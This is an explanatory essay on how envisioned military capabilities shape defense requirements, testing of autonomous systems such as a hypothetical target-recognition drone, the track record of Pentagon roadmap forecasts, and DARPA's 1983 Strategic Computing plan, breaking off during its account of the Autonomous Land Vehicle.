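# Imagined capabilities in defense requirements and their effect on AI system safety

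## How does an imagined capability become a requirement and then a test?

Armed forces order equipment years or decades before they use it, so much of their planning concerns machines that do not yet exist. An imagined capability is something planners or buyers expect a system to do, although nobody has yet shown one doing it. Military roadmaps, futures studies and procurement papers contain many examples, including drones that pick out targets without an operator and vehicles that cross a battlefield without a driver.

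Officials use these descriptions to decide which programs get money, engineers design to them, and testers draw on them when they choose the targets, weather and opponents for a trial. In the United States, the usual path runs from a roadmap or futures study to a concept of operations, then to a written requirement, a contract specification, developmental tests, operational tests and a decision to field the system. As a hypothetical example, an army might want a drone that can recognize armored vehicles by itself.

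### From the vision to the contract

A roadmap is an official document that sets out expected technologies and dates but does not order a purchase. For example, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2017) contains a plan for developing, producing, testing and operating uncrewed systems up to 2042. Its stated purpose is to provide "overarching strategic guidance" that aligns the services' goals with the department's vision, according to a passage quoted by the trade news service Inside Defense. *DOD Looks 25 Years Ahead in Unmanned Vehicle Roadmap* (Garamone, 2013) quotes a Pentagon official who similarly said that an earlier edition "articulates a vision and strategy". A futures study has less official standing. It describes how wars or technologies may look in some later decade and may not name a program. For the drone, the line in the roadmap might be that by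 2035 small aircraft will find and identify enemy vehicles without an operator.

Nobody can build or test anything from that line alone, so planners next write a concept of operations, which describes how, where and against whom they expect to use the system. In the invented case, they imagine a war in open country. An enemy armored column advances by road, the civilians have already left, and the drone circles ahead of friendly troops and attacks what it recognizes. These details largely determine the drone's operating conditions, the range of places, weather, targets, opponents and bystanders that engineers will design for and testers will use in their tests.

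The next step is the requirement, an official statement of what the system must do, against which designers, buyers and testers all measure it. For many years American requirements for joint forces went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS, which tied them to ideas about future war as a matter of official policy. Officials judged proposed capabilities by their contribution to "future joint concepts and warfighting needs", according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a reference page for the Pentagon's buyers. The council that approved requirements had among its duties identifying new capabilities "based on advances in technology and concepts of operation", according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCIDS Manual* (2018). The Pentagon began to dismantle JCIDS in August 2025 with the Department of Defense's *Reforming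 the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, a memorandum that gave the services charge of their own requirements. In December 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, warned in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* that the services' own reforms risk missing their goals.

A requirement normally has two values, a threshold, which is the minimum acceptable, and an objective, which is what the users would like. *Key System Attributes*, on the procurement reference site AcqNotes, explains that both must be measurable and testable, and that the people who set them should first weigh the maturity of the technology, the budget and the schedule. The drone's threshold might be an error rate below 1 in 1,000 when it decides whether a vehicle is armored, with 1 in 10,000 as the objective.

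Officials rate a technology's maturity using technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (proven in use). Laboratory demonstrations come at around level 4, according to GAO's *Technology Readiness Levels*. At level 6, engineers have tried a prototype in what the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels* calls a "relevant environment". At level 7 they have demonstrated a full-scale prototype there, and at level 8 they have tested the completed system. An imagined capability sits low on this scale almost by definition. The scale gives buyers a common way to judge how far off a technology is, but the rating depends a good deal on which environment counts as relevant. Reaching level 6 over a desert does not put recognition software at level 6 over a forest, and the people who assign the rating decide which environment is relevant from the same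 concept of operations.

The contractor then needs a specification, which breaks the requirement into details an engineer can build to. In Future Combat Systems, an Army program of networked crewed and robotic vehicles, the Army and its lead contractor turned 552 user requirements into 11,500 more specific ones, and later into about 90,000 for individual systems. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) called this process typical of weapon programs, except for the volume of requirements. Someone makes a choice at every step. For the drone, someone has to turn "armored vehicle" into a list, perhaps of twelve types of tank and troop carrier, photographed from certain heights with certain cameras.

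Autonomous behavior is especially hard to specify. The Department of Defense explains in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) that the details of the situations an autonomous system will meet are "fundamentally unknown at the time the requirements are being developed". It gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Systems engineers with no background in autonomy tend to make one of two mistakes. They may write overly detailed rules that conflict (the arm must touch no objects, and the arm must grasp the tool) or leave gaps (the arm must avoid everything on a list, which can never include everything that might enter the room). Or they may delete the behavior as untestable, which leaves the designer with almost no guidance.

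### From the contract to the troops

A developmental test takes place during design. Engineers usually run it to find faults and check the system against the specification. They might test the drone on thousands of stored images, then fly it over a range where the army has parked tanks and trucks. In an operational test, ordinary military users operate the system in conditions meant to resemble combat. The Department of Defense's definition in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires "realistic combat conditions", "typical military users", and a system close to the one that troops will receive. For example, a sergeant with a few weeks' training might launch the drone in the rain while other soldiers play the enemy and jam its radio.

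Senior officials then consider the test reports, cost and need when deciding whether to buy the system in quantity and issue it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads an independent office in the Pentagon, monitors the trials and reports on the results, but only for programs on an oversight list. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported from a GAO audit that in February 2026 the list included just 15 of roughly 110 active programs on the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast track that skips some of the traditional steps. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to monitor more of these programs. The services' own test agencies remain responsible for testing the rest, but no independent office at the top of the department examines whether those trials were realistic.

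### How a system can pass its tests and fail in use

Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need in the real conditions of use. The Department of Defense instruction defines both words only for models and simulations, but the distinction is the same. Analysts verify a simulation by comparing it with the developer's description and specifications, and validate it by comparing it with the real world, given its intended uses.

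Verification can succeed while validation fails because verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks it against its intended use. Suppose the drone's specification lists twelve armored vehicles as targets and four kinds of army truck as things it must not attack. The contractor builds software that sorts those sixteen vehicles almost perfectly, and the engineers correctly report that the drone meets its specification. Then the army sends it to a farming district at harvest time, where people still live and tracked harvesters move along the roads. The software has never had to tell a harvester from a troop carrier, so the drone is dangerous even though no engineer has broken a rule or falsified a result.

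A useful machine can also fail verification. A drone could do everything the soldiers in the trial needed and still miss its range or speed threshold because somebody copied an extravagant figure from a roadmap.

A gap in the paperwork often does little harm when a person is at the controls. A pilot who sees a harvester knows what it is, even if no document mentions one. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, concepts of operations traditionally leave many assumptions unstated because people can be relied on to infer them. The designer of an autonomous system needs those assumptions in writing. The guidebook also warns that autonomy moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester, who have to foresee what an operator would once have noticed on the spot.

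Testers could in principle catch the omission, but under the rules they plan the test from the same description of the war. The Department of Defense instruction on operational testing says that the test team and program manager take their scenarios from the concept of operations or from related lists of missions and tasks. The threats are those "expected within the program's life cycle". The glossary defines "operationally relevant" conditions as those that a unit equipped with the system expects to encounter. If the planners expected tanks on open roads and no civilians, a test team can follow all these rules and test the system only under those conditions.

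The rules for artificial intelligence add a safeguard but repeat part of the same problem. In *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense tells testers to hold back an independent set of data that developers never see, which prevents a contractor from training software on the test data. But testers are to build that set from "pre-existing scenarios", such as the department's own planning scenarios, so both sets of data can reflect the same assumptions about the enemy and the terrain. The department evidently saw this risk, because it also requires new examples from outside the training data to check that the system copes with changing conditions. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

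The rules cover bystanders unevenly. The manual requires testers to evaluate system safety, which is the control of hazards from a whole system, including its software, its operators and the setting in which people use it. Its examples of harm are to "users, equipment, or other systems". People who live nearby are covered elsewhere, for instance in the instruction's definition of lethality, which includes collateral damage. The rules give a test team authority to include civilians in a trial, but the team still has to decide who those civilians are and what they are doing.

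Testers also have some influence on requirements. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation advises the council on requirements and concepts, and the guidebook recommends involving testers while officials are still writing the requirement. If a tester thinks to ask at that stage what the drone should do about farm machinery, officials may add a line about it.

### How many trials the drone needs

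The size of the problem becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose the drone's true error rate is p. The chance that it gets one trial right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n independent trials right in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Testers who want 95% confidence look for a run so long that a drone exactly at the limit would manage it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

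For the threshold of p = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, the testers need about 2,995 trials without an error. If the drone makes one error, they need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim. The objective of 1 in 10,000 requires ten times as many trials as the threshold, close to 30,000 without an error, so an ambitious number in a requirement can greatly increase the amount of testing needed.

That is for one set of conditions. If the specification names five kinds of weather (clear, rain, snow, fog and dust), four kinds of light (midday, low sun, dusk and night) and three kinds of terrain (desert, farmland and forest edge), there are sixty combinations.

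| Claim, at 95% confidence | Combinations | Trials, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 in one combination | 1 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 in each combination | 60 | 179,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 in each combination | 60 | about 1.8 million |
| Any claim about a condition missing from the plan | 0 | 0 |

At one trial a minute, around the clock, the roughly 180,000 trials for the threshold would take about four months, and longer if testers had to wait for conditions such as fog at dusk over a forest. Sixty is also very small compared with the billions or trillions of combinations that the Department of Defense, in its guidebook, estimates could easily arise from factors such as temperature, sun angle, vegetation, surface, pedestrians, wildlife, enemy actions and friendly forces.

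No program tests on that scale, so testers run fewer trials. They might spread 2,995 trials over all sixty combinations, about fifty in each. A result with no errors then supports a claim about the average error rate but is weak evidence about any single combination. For example, a drone could make no errors in fifty-nine combinations but get one vehicle in fifty wrong in snow at dusk by the forest. Its average error rate would be 1 in 3,000, which meets the requirement, but its error rate in that one setting would be twenty times the limit. Fifty trials in that setting would show no errors about 36% of the time.

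Statistical design reduces the number of physical tests needed. Testers choose a spread of conditions and use a model to estimate performance in between, and they can add millions of simulated trials. This works well for a radio or an engine because performance tends to change gradually with heat or distance. The guidebook cautions that machine learning components may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts their output, which makes it risky to reason from tested conditions to untested ones. Simulations also contain only the objects that somebody programmed into them.

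None of these methods helps with the harvesters, because harvesters are missing from the list of combinations and so get no trials. With n = 0, the formula gives a probability of 1 of seeing no errors, whatever the error rate. A drone that attacks every harvester it meets would therefore have the same test record as one that attacks none. More trials of the sixty known combinations would raise the testers' confidence in the drone without measuring how it responds to farm machinery.

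A condition that planners left out on purpose is less dangerous than one that nobody noticed was missing, because planners can warn users about it. If the army decides that testing in towns costs too much, it can write "not for use in towns" in the manual, and a commander can obey.

This is also the best argument for ambitious visions in defense planning. Before a war, planners can only imagine the conditions that no army has yet met. If a futures study had described fighting among farms and refugees, the test range would have included harvesters.

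### Effects on what gets built and on how testers test it

An imagined capability can affect safety by influencing which machine an army buys. The roadmap in the example led the army to a drone that recognizes and attacks vehicles by itself. If the army had imagined a different capability, it might have bought a drone that sends pictures to a soldier, or spent the money on something else. Each choice has its own hazards. The drone with an operator, for example, depends on a radio link and on a tired person's judgment. Better testing can measure these hazards, but by then the army has already chosen which ones to accept.

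The effect on testing begins once the army has made that choice. The same drone, with the same software, could face a test plan full of civilians and farm traffic or one with neither, depending on what its planners expected. A roadmap may be right that recognition drones are coming but wrong about where they will fight, in which case the army gets a useful machine and a misleading test record. Finding an effect on what armies build requires comparing the programs that visions favored with those that officials cancelled or never funded, while finding an effect on testing requires comparing the conditions in a test plan with those in which the system later worked or failed.

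## Who writes the visions, and how accurate have their forecasts been?

Many organizations describe future weapons, for different reasons. In the United States, staff in the Office of the Secretary of Defense write roadmaps for the whole department, and planners in each service write their own. Research agencies describe machines they want universities and companies to invent. Congress sometimes writes a vision into law, contractors promote equipment they hope to sell, and several armed forces have hired science-fiction authors.

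The Pentagon's roadmaps for uncrewed systems are the easiest of these visions to check, because a new edition has appeared every few years since 2001 and some include dates. The early editions covered only aircraft, and those from 2007 on also covered vehicles and vessels. The services also wrote their own plans. In a 2009 plan that looked about four decades ahead, the Air Force foresaw drones flying as wingmen beside crewed aircraft, with one pilot directing several of them as a swarm, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009).

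The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research, sets out its visions mainly in calls for proposals, although in 1983 it published a full plan for military AI called Strategic Computing. Contractors also give input. According to the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011), the Pentagon surveyed large and small companies, commands, laboratories and universities about the previous edition before writing the new one.

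Science-fiction exercises are more recent. In 2016 the Marine Corps published *Science Fiction Futures*, short stories about war between 2030 and 2045 that service members wrote with help from professional authors. France's defense ministry announced a "Red Team" of science-fiction writers in 2019, and the British Ministry of Defence published *Stories from Tomorrow* in 2023, with fiction by August Cole and P. W. Singer. The organizers wanted planners to think about how people might use or misuse a new technology. Stories can include the civilians, bad weather and confused orders that a technology chart leaves out, but their writers don't have to predict the future accurately.

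### How the visions steer money

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) recommends where money should go, and most of its technology reviews end with a "Recommended Investment Strategy". For processors, the department advised its laboratories to rely on the commercial computer industry and spend their own money on algorithms and radiation-tolerant circuits. For airframes, it wanted them to look into aircraft skins made of genetically engineered polymers. The laboratories and DARPA planned to spend $1.66 billion on 79 research projects for uncrewed aircraft in fiscal 2005 to 2009, up from $1.24 billion and 60 projects in 2000.

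The roadmaps can also affect public spending that has no line in any program's budget. In its 2011 roadmap, the Department of Defense said it wanted to help companies shape their "independent research and development", research that contractors choose for themselves. American contractors can charge much of this work to the government as overhead. The 2011 roadmap opens with stories set in the 2030s, in which a robot submarine ties itself to a hostile vessel and dozens of machines clean up a nuclear accident in Alaska. The department cautioned that these stories "do not serve as requirements".

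Congress has stronger tools because it can set requirements by law. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2007, it told the Pentagon to prefer uncrewed systems in new programs and, before developing a crewed system, to certify that an uncrewed one could not do the job.

Even so, visions do not directly control budgets, and a place in a roadmap has been weak protection for a program. The first goal in the 2005 edition was a joint uncrewed combat aircraft, J-UCAS, but the Pentagon ended the joint program within months of publication. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014) presents a 25-year vision for uncrewed systems, but it also reports that research and procurement money for uncrewed aircraft had just fallen by 33.4% in a single year.

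### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Some scholars think visions work less directly, by shaping what a community takes for granted. They call such a vision a sociotechnical imaginary, meaning a shared picture, backed by institutions, of a desirable future that people expect to reach through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009 in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as able to contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a way to develop the nation. The technology was much the same in both countries, but their governments regulated and promoted it differently.

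Lucy Suchman, a sociologist of technology, applied a similar idea to military AI in *Imaginaries of Omniscience* (2023). In Pentagon programs for automating intelligence, she found a recurring picture of a complete, real-time view of the battlefield. She argues that this picture depends on treating ambiguity on the ground as noise that better sensors and software will filter out. If she is right, this matters for safety, because planners who see ambiguity as a temporary defect in their data have little reason to include it in a system's operating conditions.

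*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), the largest study of this kind, looks at how the Pentagon asks for research. The researchers started with 46,175 federal grant solicitations and kept the 7,187 PDF documents that came from the Department of Defense between 2007 and 2023. They built a searchable database, grouped the yearly reissues of the same program, and used a statistical model to sort passages by topic. They then read selected documents closely, particularly those from three basic-research programs and a set of DARPA calls that mention AI.

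They found a recurring argument that they call the "one small problem" caveat. A solicitation first praises what a technique has achieved, then names an obstacle to military use and offers money to remove it. A 2021 call, for example, credits reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, but expresses doubt that it will work on practical problems. This argument lets a vision persist despite disappointing results, because each failure becomes a reason for more research.

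Attitudes toward deep learning changed quickly. In 2018, one solicitation described its "crippling fragility", and several programs refused proposals that used it. By 2020, another solicitation cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads as evidence for machine learning. Widder and colleagues point out that such cars were then still limited to trials in narrowly defined areas. In 2021, officials predicted, without citing a source, that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years.

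Some goals also returned after long gaps. In 2010 DARPA wanted a "smart camera" that could watch a scene, recognize actions such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and predict what people would do next. In 2022 it again asked for software to analyze activity in images and video, but with a human analyst who would work with the machine and teach it.

### Influence or resemblance?

These studies show that many military documents contain the same visions of the future. It is harder to show that these visions caused anyone to build a particular machine.

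The evidence for influence is strongest when researchers apply for funding. A fellowship call for "blue sky" research also requires a connection to "long-term national security needs", so applicants have an incentive to describe their work in those terms. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense. Widder and colleagues also cite Gururaja and others, who concluded that the department changed the course of research on language processing when it moved from patient funding to regular benchmark tests. That effect came from a change in the funding rules, and a vision of future war may have had little to do with it.

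Other evidence in the study suggests the opposite. New techniques tended to appear in the solicitations shortly after they became popular among academics. A 2024 call for work on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing synthetic data, came a decade after academics invented them. In such cases the Pentagon seems to have adopted ideas from universities. The authors accept this, and describe the relationship as "mutual enlistment".

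The method also has limits. The study calls its analysis indicative and does not count how often the caveat occurs. It does not compare military solicitations with civilian ones, although a health agency asking for cancer research would probably also praise past progress and then name an unsolved problem. The most important limit is that a solicitation is only a request, and the study acknowledges that examining the contracts awarded would deepen the work. To demonstrate influence on a weapon, someone would have to follow a phrase from a solicitation into an award, a prototype and a requirement, and compare it with ideas that went unfunded. Until then, the study is good evidence of how officials and researchers talk and what they offer to pay for, but weak evidence of what troops receive.

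### What the roadmaps predicted

Some of the visions contain forecasts for dates that have now arrived. The best-known picture of progress is a chart in the 2005 roadmap that plots ten "autonomous control levels" against time, from 1955 to 2025. An aircraft at level 1 flies under remote guidance. At level 4 it replans its own route, at level 5 it coordinates with a group, and level 10 is "fully autonomous swarms". The department labelled the chart a trend, so it does not amount to a promise that swarms would arrive by 2025.

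The trade press took the document more literally. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005) described the roadmap as a "forecast and plan" in which some aircraft would be "near-sentient robots" within two decades, capable of airlift, long-range strike and air-to-air combat. In *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems*, an article by the military news service DVIDS about a later roadmap, a Pentagon official was more careful, saying only that AI "may one day" produce "thinking" systems.

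The table compares the main forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Edition | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Diameter Bomb in use on the F-15E fighter | 2005 | 2007 | In use in 2006 |
| Supercomputers as fast as a human brain, taken as 100 trillion instructions a second | 2005 | About 2015 | Passed 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second in 2005 |
| A processor of that speed for about $10,000 | 2005 | 2030 | Graphics cards at about $2,000 in 2025 |
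| Fully autonomous swarms | 2005 | Chart ends in 2025 | Small cooperating groups in combat by 2025 |
| Autonomous ground "wingman" for Marines with human-like tactics | 2014 | 2017–2022 | Not fielded by 2022 |
| Robotic wingmen for crewed aircraft | 2017 | "Mid-term" of a plan to 2042 | Prototypes flew in 2025 |
| Swarms that support soldiers with surveillance or air strikes | 2017 | "Far-term" of the same plan | Not yet due |

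The Department of Defense's forecast of computing speed was right and, if anything, too cautious. (An arithmetic operation is not quite the same as an instruction, but the difference is too small to change the result.) The department's mistake was to use computing speed to predict what aircraft could do. In 2005 it imagined that a robot fighter would get the equivalent of the Navy's Top Gun course through a download lasting seconds, though a few pages later it conceded that nobody knew how much software would amount to "thinking". By 2025 anyone could buy a processor with the forecast speed, but no air force had downloadable software equivalent to the Top Gun course.

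The bomb is a small example of the same difference. The Air Force planned to put it first on the F-15E and later on other aircraft, including J-UCAS. The bomb arrived early, but J-UCAS was never fielded.

Forecasts of individual missions have been more accurate than forecasts of general autonomy. A robotic helicopter carried cargo for the Marines in Afghanistan from 2011 to 2014. In late 2025, almost exactly twenty years after the magazine's article, uncrewed Turkish and Australian jets shot down target drones with air-to-air missiles. Each of these aircraft did a job that its designers had defined narrowly, and none was near-sentient.

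Swarms have come more slowly. In 2016 the Pentagon released 103 tiny drones from fighter jets in a demonstration. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units were using small groups of drones, often three, that coordinated the timing of their strikes after a person had chosen the target. That is roughly level 5 or 6 on the old chart. By 2017 the Department of Defense had become more cautious. In that year's roadmap, it put swarms of mixed aircraft in the last stage of a plan running to 2042 and wrote that it had no weapon able to find, select and attack targets without an operator's input.

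The ground forecast in the 2014 edition was the most specific about behavior and the most clearly wrong. The Department of Defense expected Marine rifle squads to get vehicles capable of "tactical decision making while in enemy contact" between 2017 and 2022. The Marines began to receive an uncrewed vehicle in 2024, but it is a missile launcher that they steer remotely or set to follow another truck. In the same chapter as the forecast, the department admitted that it had not identified "specific pathways" for introducing the technologies behind greater autonomy, so no engineering plan supported the dates.

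In 2005 the department set a goal for uncrewed aircraft to see and avoid other aircraft by themselves. It was still developing the technology in its 2014 roadmap, and in 2017 it listed in-air collision avoidance as an advance needed in the near term. Peacetime flying depends on this safety function, but it moved through the roadmaps more slowly than bolder ideas did.

### The goal of one-third

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2001, Congress set a goal that one-third of the aircraft in the deep-strike fleet be uncrewed by 2010, and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Deep-strike aircraft attack targets far behind enemy lines, usually flying through air defenses to reach them.

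The armed forces missed both goals. In 2010 crewed bombers and fighters still did this work. The Predator and Reaper drones carried missiles, but they flew where the enemy had weak air defenses. In 2015 the Army had thousands of small robots for bomb disposal and scouting, but no uncrewed combat vehicles in its operational units.

Yet the military did reach almost one-third, in a way that Congress had not specified. Gertler (2012), in the Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems*, found that uncrewed aircraft had grown from 5% of all American military aircraft in 2005 to 31%. Most of them were Ravens, which a soldier launches by hand to look over the next hill. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had created an urgent demand for surveillance, and small drones could meet it with existing technology. Congress was right that drones would become common but wrong about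 their type and purpose, which determine the hazards an army has to test for. An army testing Ravens has to consider that one may fall on someone's roof, but not that it may attack the wrong town, as a malfunctioning uncrewed bomber might.

### Why the Defense Science Board rejected autonomy levels

Several of these forecasts depend on the idea that machines advance through levels of autonomy over time. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using such levels. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the board reviewed many of the scales the department had paid for and concluded that they did little to help designers.

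The board reasoned in part that a single aircraft does many things at once, with different amounts of human involvement. A drone may land by itself but, on the same flight, need a person to identify every vehicle it sees. The amount of human involvement can also change during a mission, for instance when the radio link fails. A single number for the whole aircraft hides these differences. The board also thought that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how people and computers share the work. It advised program managers to set out which decisions they would delegate to the machine, at which stage of the mission and at which level of command, and what they would give up by doing so.

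The roadmaps support this criticism. The ten levels of 2005 had become four by 2011, running from "human operated" to "fully autonomous". On the new scale, the Department of Defense put the firing decisions of its armed drones at level 1. It put certain defensive weapons on ships and bases at level 3, and noted that it had operated those for decades. The older weapons could rank higher because they have an easier task, which is to shoot at fast objects coming toward a ship, often with few other objects nearby. How much a machine can safely do alone depends heavily on its surroundings, and neither scale measures those.

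An autonomy level is nearly useless to a tester as a requirement. For example, "The aircraft shall operate at level 6" doesn't specify the targets, the weather or an acceptable error rate. Attempts to define autonomous weapons in policy and law have similar problems.

### A more favorable score

The best evidence that military visions can be accurate comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) by Kott and Perconti, two senior officials at the Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 statements about the year 2020, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided", from forecasts made around the 1990s. Their five sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the papers of an Army study called Army After Next, and *The War in 2020*, a 1991 novel by the Army intelligence officer Ralph Peters.

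Ten Army scientists, all civilians with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience, then judged the statements in their own fields. They made 637 assessments, each scored from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had brought the system to technology readiness level 8, offered it for sale, or put it into operation, even as an experiment. Where the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

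The average score was 0.76. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81%) scored at least 0.5. If a forecast has to score above 0.5 to count, the number drops to 59, or 73%. The results varied a good deal by subject:

| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
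| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

The 38 statements about information technologies averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about physical technologies. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0044, or 0.035 with the stricter cutoff). Kott and Perconti cite a similar pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, which were about 80% correct for computers and communications and less than 50% correct for everything else.

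These are respectable numbers, but the test was generous in several ways. Some statements were easy to get right, such as "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield" and "UAVs will be used as scouts", which drones had already done in Vietnam. The authors also left out predictions too vague to judge. However, they removed caveats, turning "possible if research succeeds" into a plain prediction, which probably made some forecasters look worse than they were. The assessors worked for the same army whose long-range planning the study supports, and they scored forecasts for 2020 two years early.

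How accurate a forecast appears depends most on the standard of success. In the published sample of scores, six of eight assessors gave full marks to the statement "A tank (or gun, or mortar) will operate unmanned", because a single working system anywhere in the world was enough. Congress had asked for one-third of the American fleet to be unmanned and got none. Both results are correct, and they describe the same technology in the same period. A planner who reads only the assessors' scores might conclude that robotic tanks were on schedule.

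Other studies with stricter rules have found much lower accuracy. In one that Kott and Perconti discuss, a forecast counted as correct only if it missed the year of the event by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. By that rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Program managers need accurate dates because they have to sign contracts for delivery in a particular year.

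The forecasts do best on Kott and Perconti's third measure, with 72 of the 81 statements (89%) pointing to areas where research had advanced and was still being funded in 2018. This figure is hard to interpret because armies fund research partly on the basis of such forecasts. A field may be active because the forecasters were right, or because their forecasts persuaded armies to fund it.

The authors acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared without being predicted, which may be the most serious gap in their assessment. They consider such a failure "just as serious" as a false prediction. They also excluded the sources' forecasts about how and where armies would fight, although they found many of these very perceptive. The score of 0.76 therefore covers only predictions about whether a machine would exist, not about the conditions of its use.

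### When forecasters expect too little

The roadmaps mostly expected autonomy too soon, whereas recent forecasts about AI have underestimated progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of these forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions, and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

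Todd's forecasts covered a short period and measures such as test scores and company revenue, so they do not show that a robot vehicle will soon be able to cross a muddy field under fire. They do fit the older pattern, in which forecasts of information technology were more accurate than forecasts of vehicles and weapons, and were sometimes too cautious. An autonomous weapon contains both kinds of technology. Its software may improve faster than planners expect while its sensors, engines and radio links improve more slowly. If so, a single forecast date or capability level for the whole system will be wrong about the software, the hardware or both.

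Overestimates and underestimates also cause different problems. Planners who expect too much write a requirement that nobody can meet, and the failure usually becomes visible during development. If they expect too little, a capable system can become available before anyone has written a requirement or a test for it. The Department of Defense allowed for such surprises in 2017, predicting that "some unidentified emerging technology" would probably disrupt its plans by the time the roadmap came out.

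## What happened when DARPA planned military AI in 1983?

In October 1983 DARPA published *Strategic Computing*, a plan for military AI with goals that ran to 1993, many of them precise enough to check. The agency proposed to spend about $600 million over the first five years on computers that could see, understand speech, reason and plan.

DARPA's military argument began with an example from a recent war, in which one side's radar failed in a situation its designers had not foreseen. The radar was supposed to follow aircraft automatically through any maneuver, but the enemy owned the same model and found a way to defeat it. Four aircraft approached close together and then turned in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar wavered around the midpoint between them until it had lost all four. The solution was simple, but engineers at home needed several days to program it, test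 it and fly it to the front.

DARPA expected AI to help with such surprises. It was most enthusiastic about expert systems, programs that apply written rules gathered from specialists. People can read these rules and change them quickly, so troops might not have to wait for new software from home.

### Using applications to "pull" research

DARPA called its method "pull". Managers would choose a demanding military application, work out which abilities it needed, and use those needs to set goals for research on software, computers and chips. For example, a driverless vehicle needs vision, and vision at high speed needs a computer that is very fast and small enough for the vehicle to carry.

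Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and conceived the program, distrusted this approach. He thought nobody could predict where research would lead and wanted to fund a broad range of it. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed Congress would pay only for something it could picture, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Cooper prevailed, and DARPA publicly justified the budget with three imagined machines.

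DARPA described an autonomous vehicle that would scout for the Army. It would drive up to 50 km across country at speeds up to 60 km/h, plan its own route, identify targets and report what it found. The pilot's associate, a talking assistant in a fighter cockpit, would monitor the aircraft, warn of threats and advise on tactics. The battle management system would help the commander of an aircraft carrier group by estimating the enemy's intentions, proposing courses of action and predicting the result of each.

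DARPA made these choices partly to meet military needs and partly to involve all three services. In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the program, Roland and Shiman (2002) found that Kahn first proposed an underwater vehicle, which would have had no terrain to cross and few obstacles to avoid. The Navy already had secret research in that area, so he reluctantly accepted a land vehicle for the Army. The switch made the vehicle's operating conditions much harder, for reasons that had little to do with what AI could do.

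Clinton Kelly, who organized the vehicle program, asked experienced vision researchers for a reasonable schedule and thought their answers far too cautious. He recalled, "I took those numbers and sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers objected, and both sides accepted a compromise that Kelly thought was too easy and the researchers still thought was too hard. The Army had not asked for any of the speeds in the schedule, and at the time it had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle.

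DARPA estimated the computing power needed by scaling up from laboratory experiments. One university robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it moved along a corridor. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's long-range goals would require a trillion operations a second for vision alone, about 10,000 times what an affordable computer could do. Together, the computers on board had to weigh less than about 230 kg and use less than a kilowatt.

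### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) on an eight-wheeled chassis and tested it near Denver. It was about three meters high and had a color video camera at the front. Later in 1985 the engineers added a laser scanner, which swept a beam over an area 80° wide and 30° high twice a second and measured the distance to surfaces up to 20 m away.

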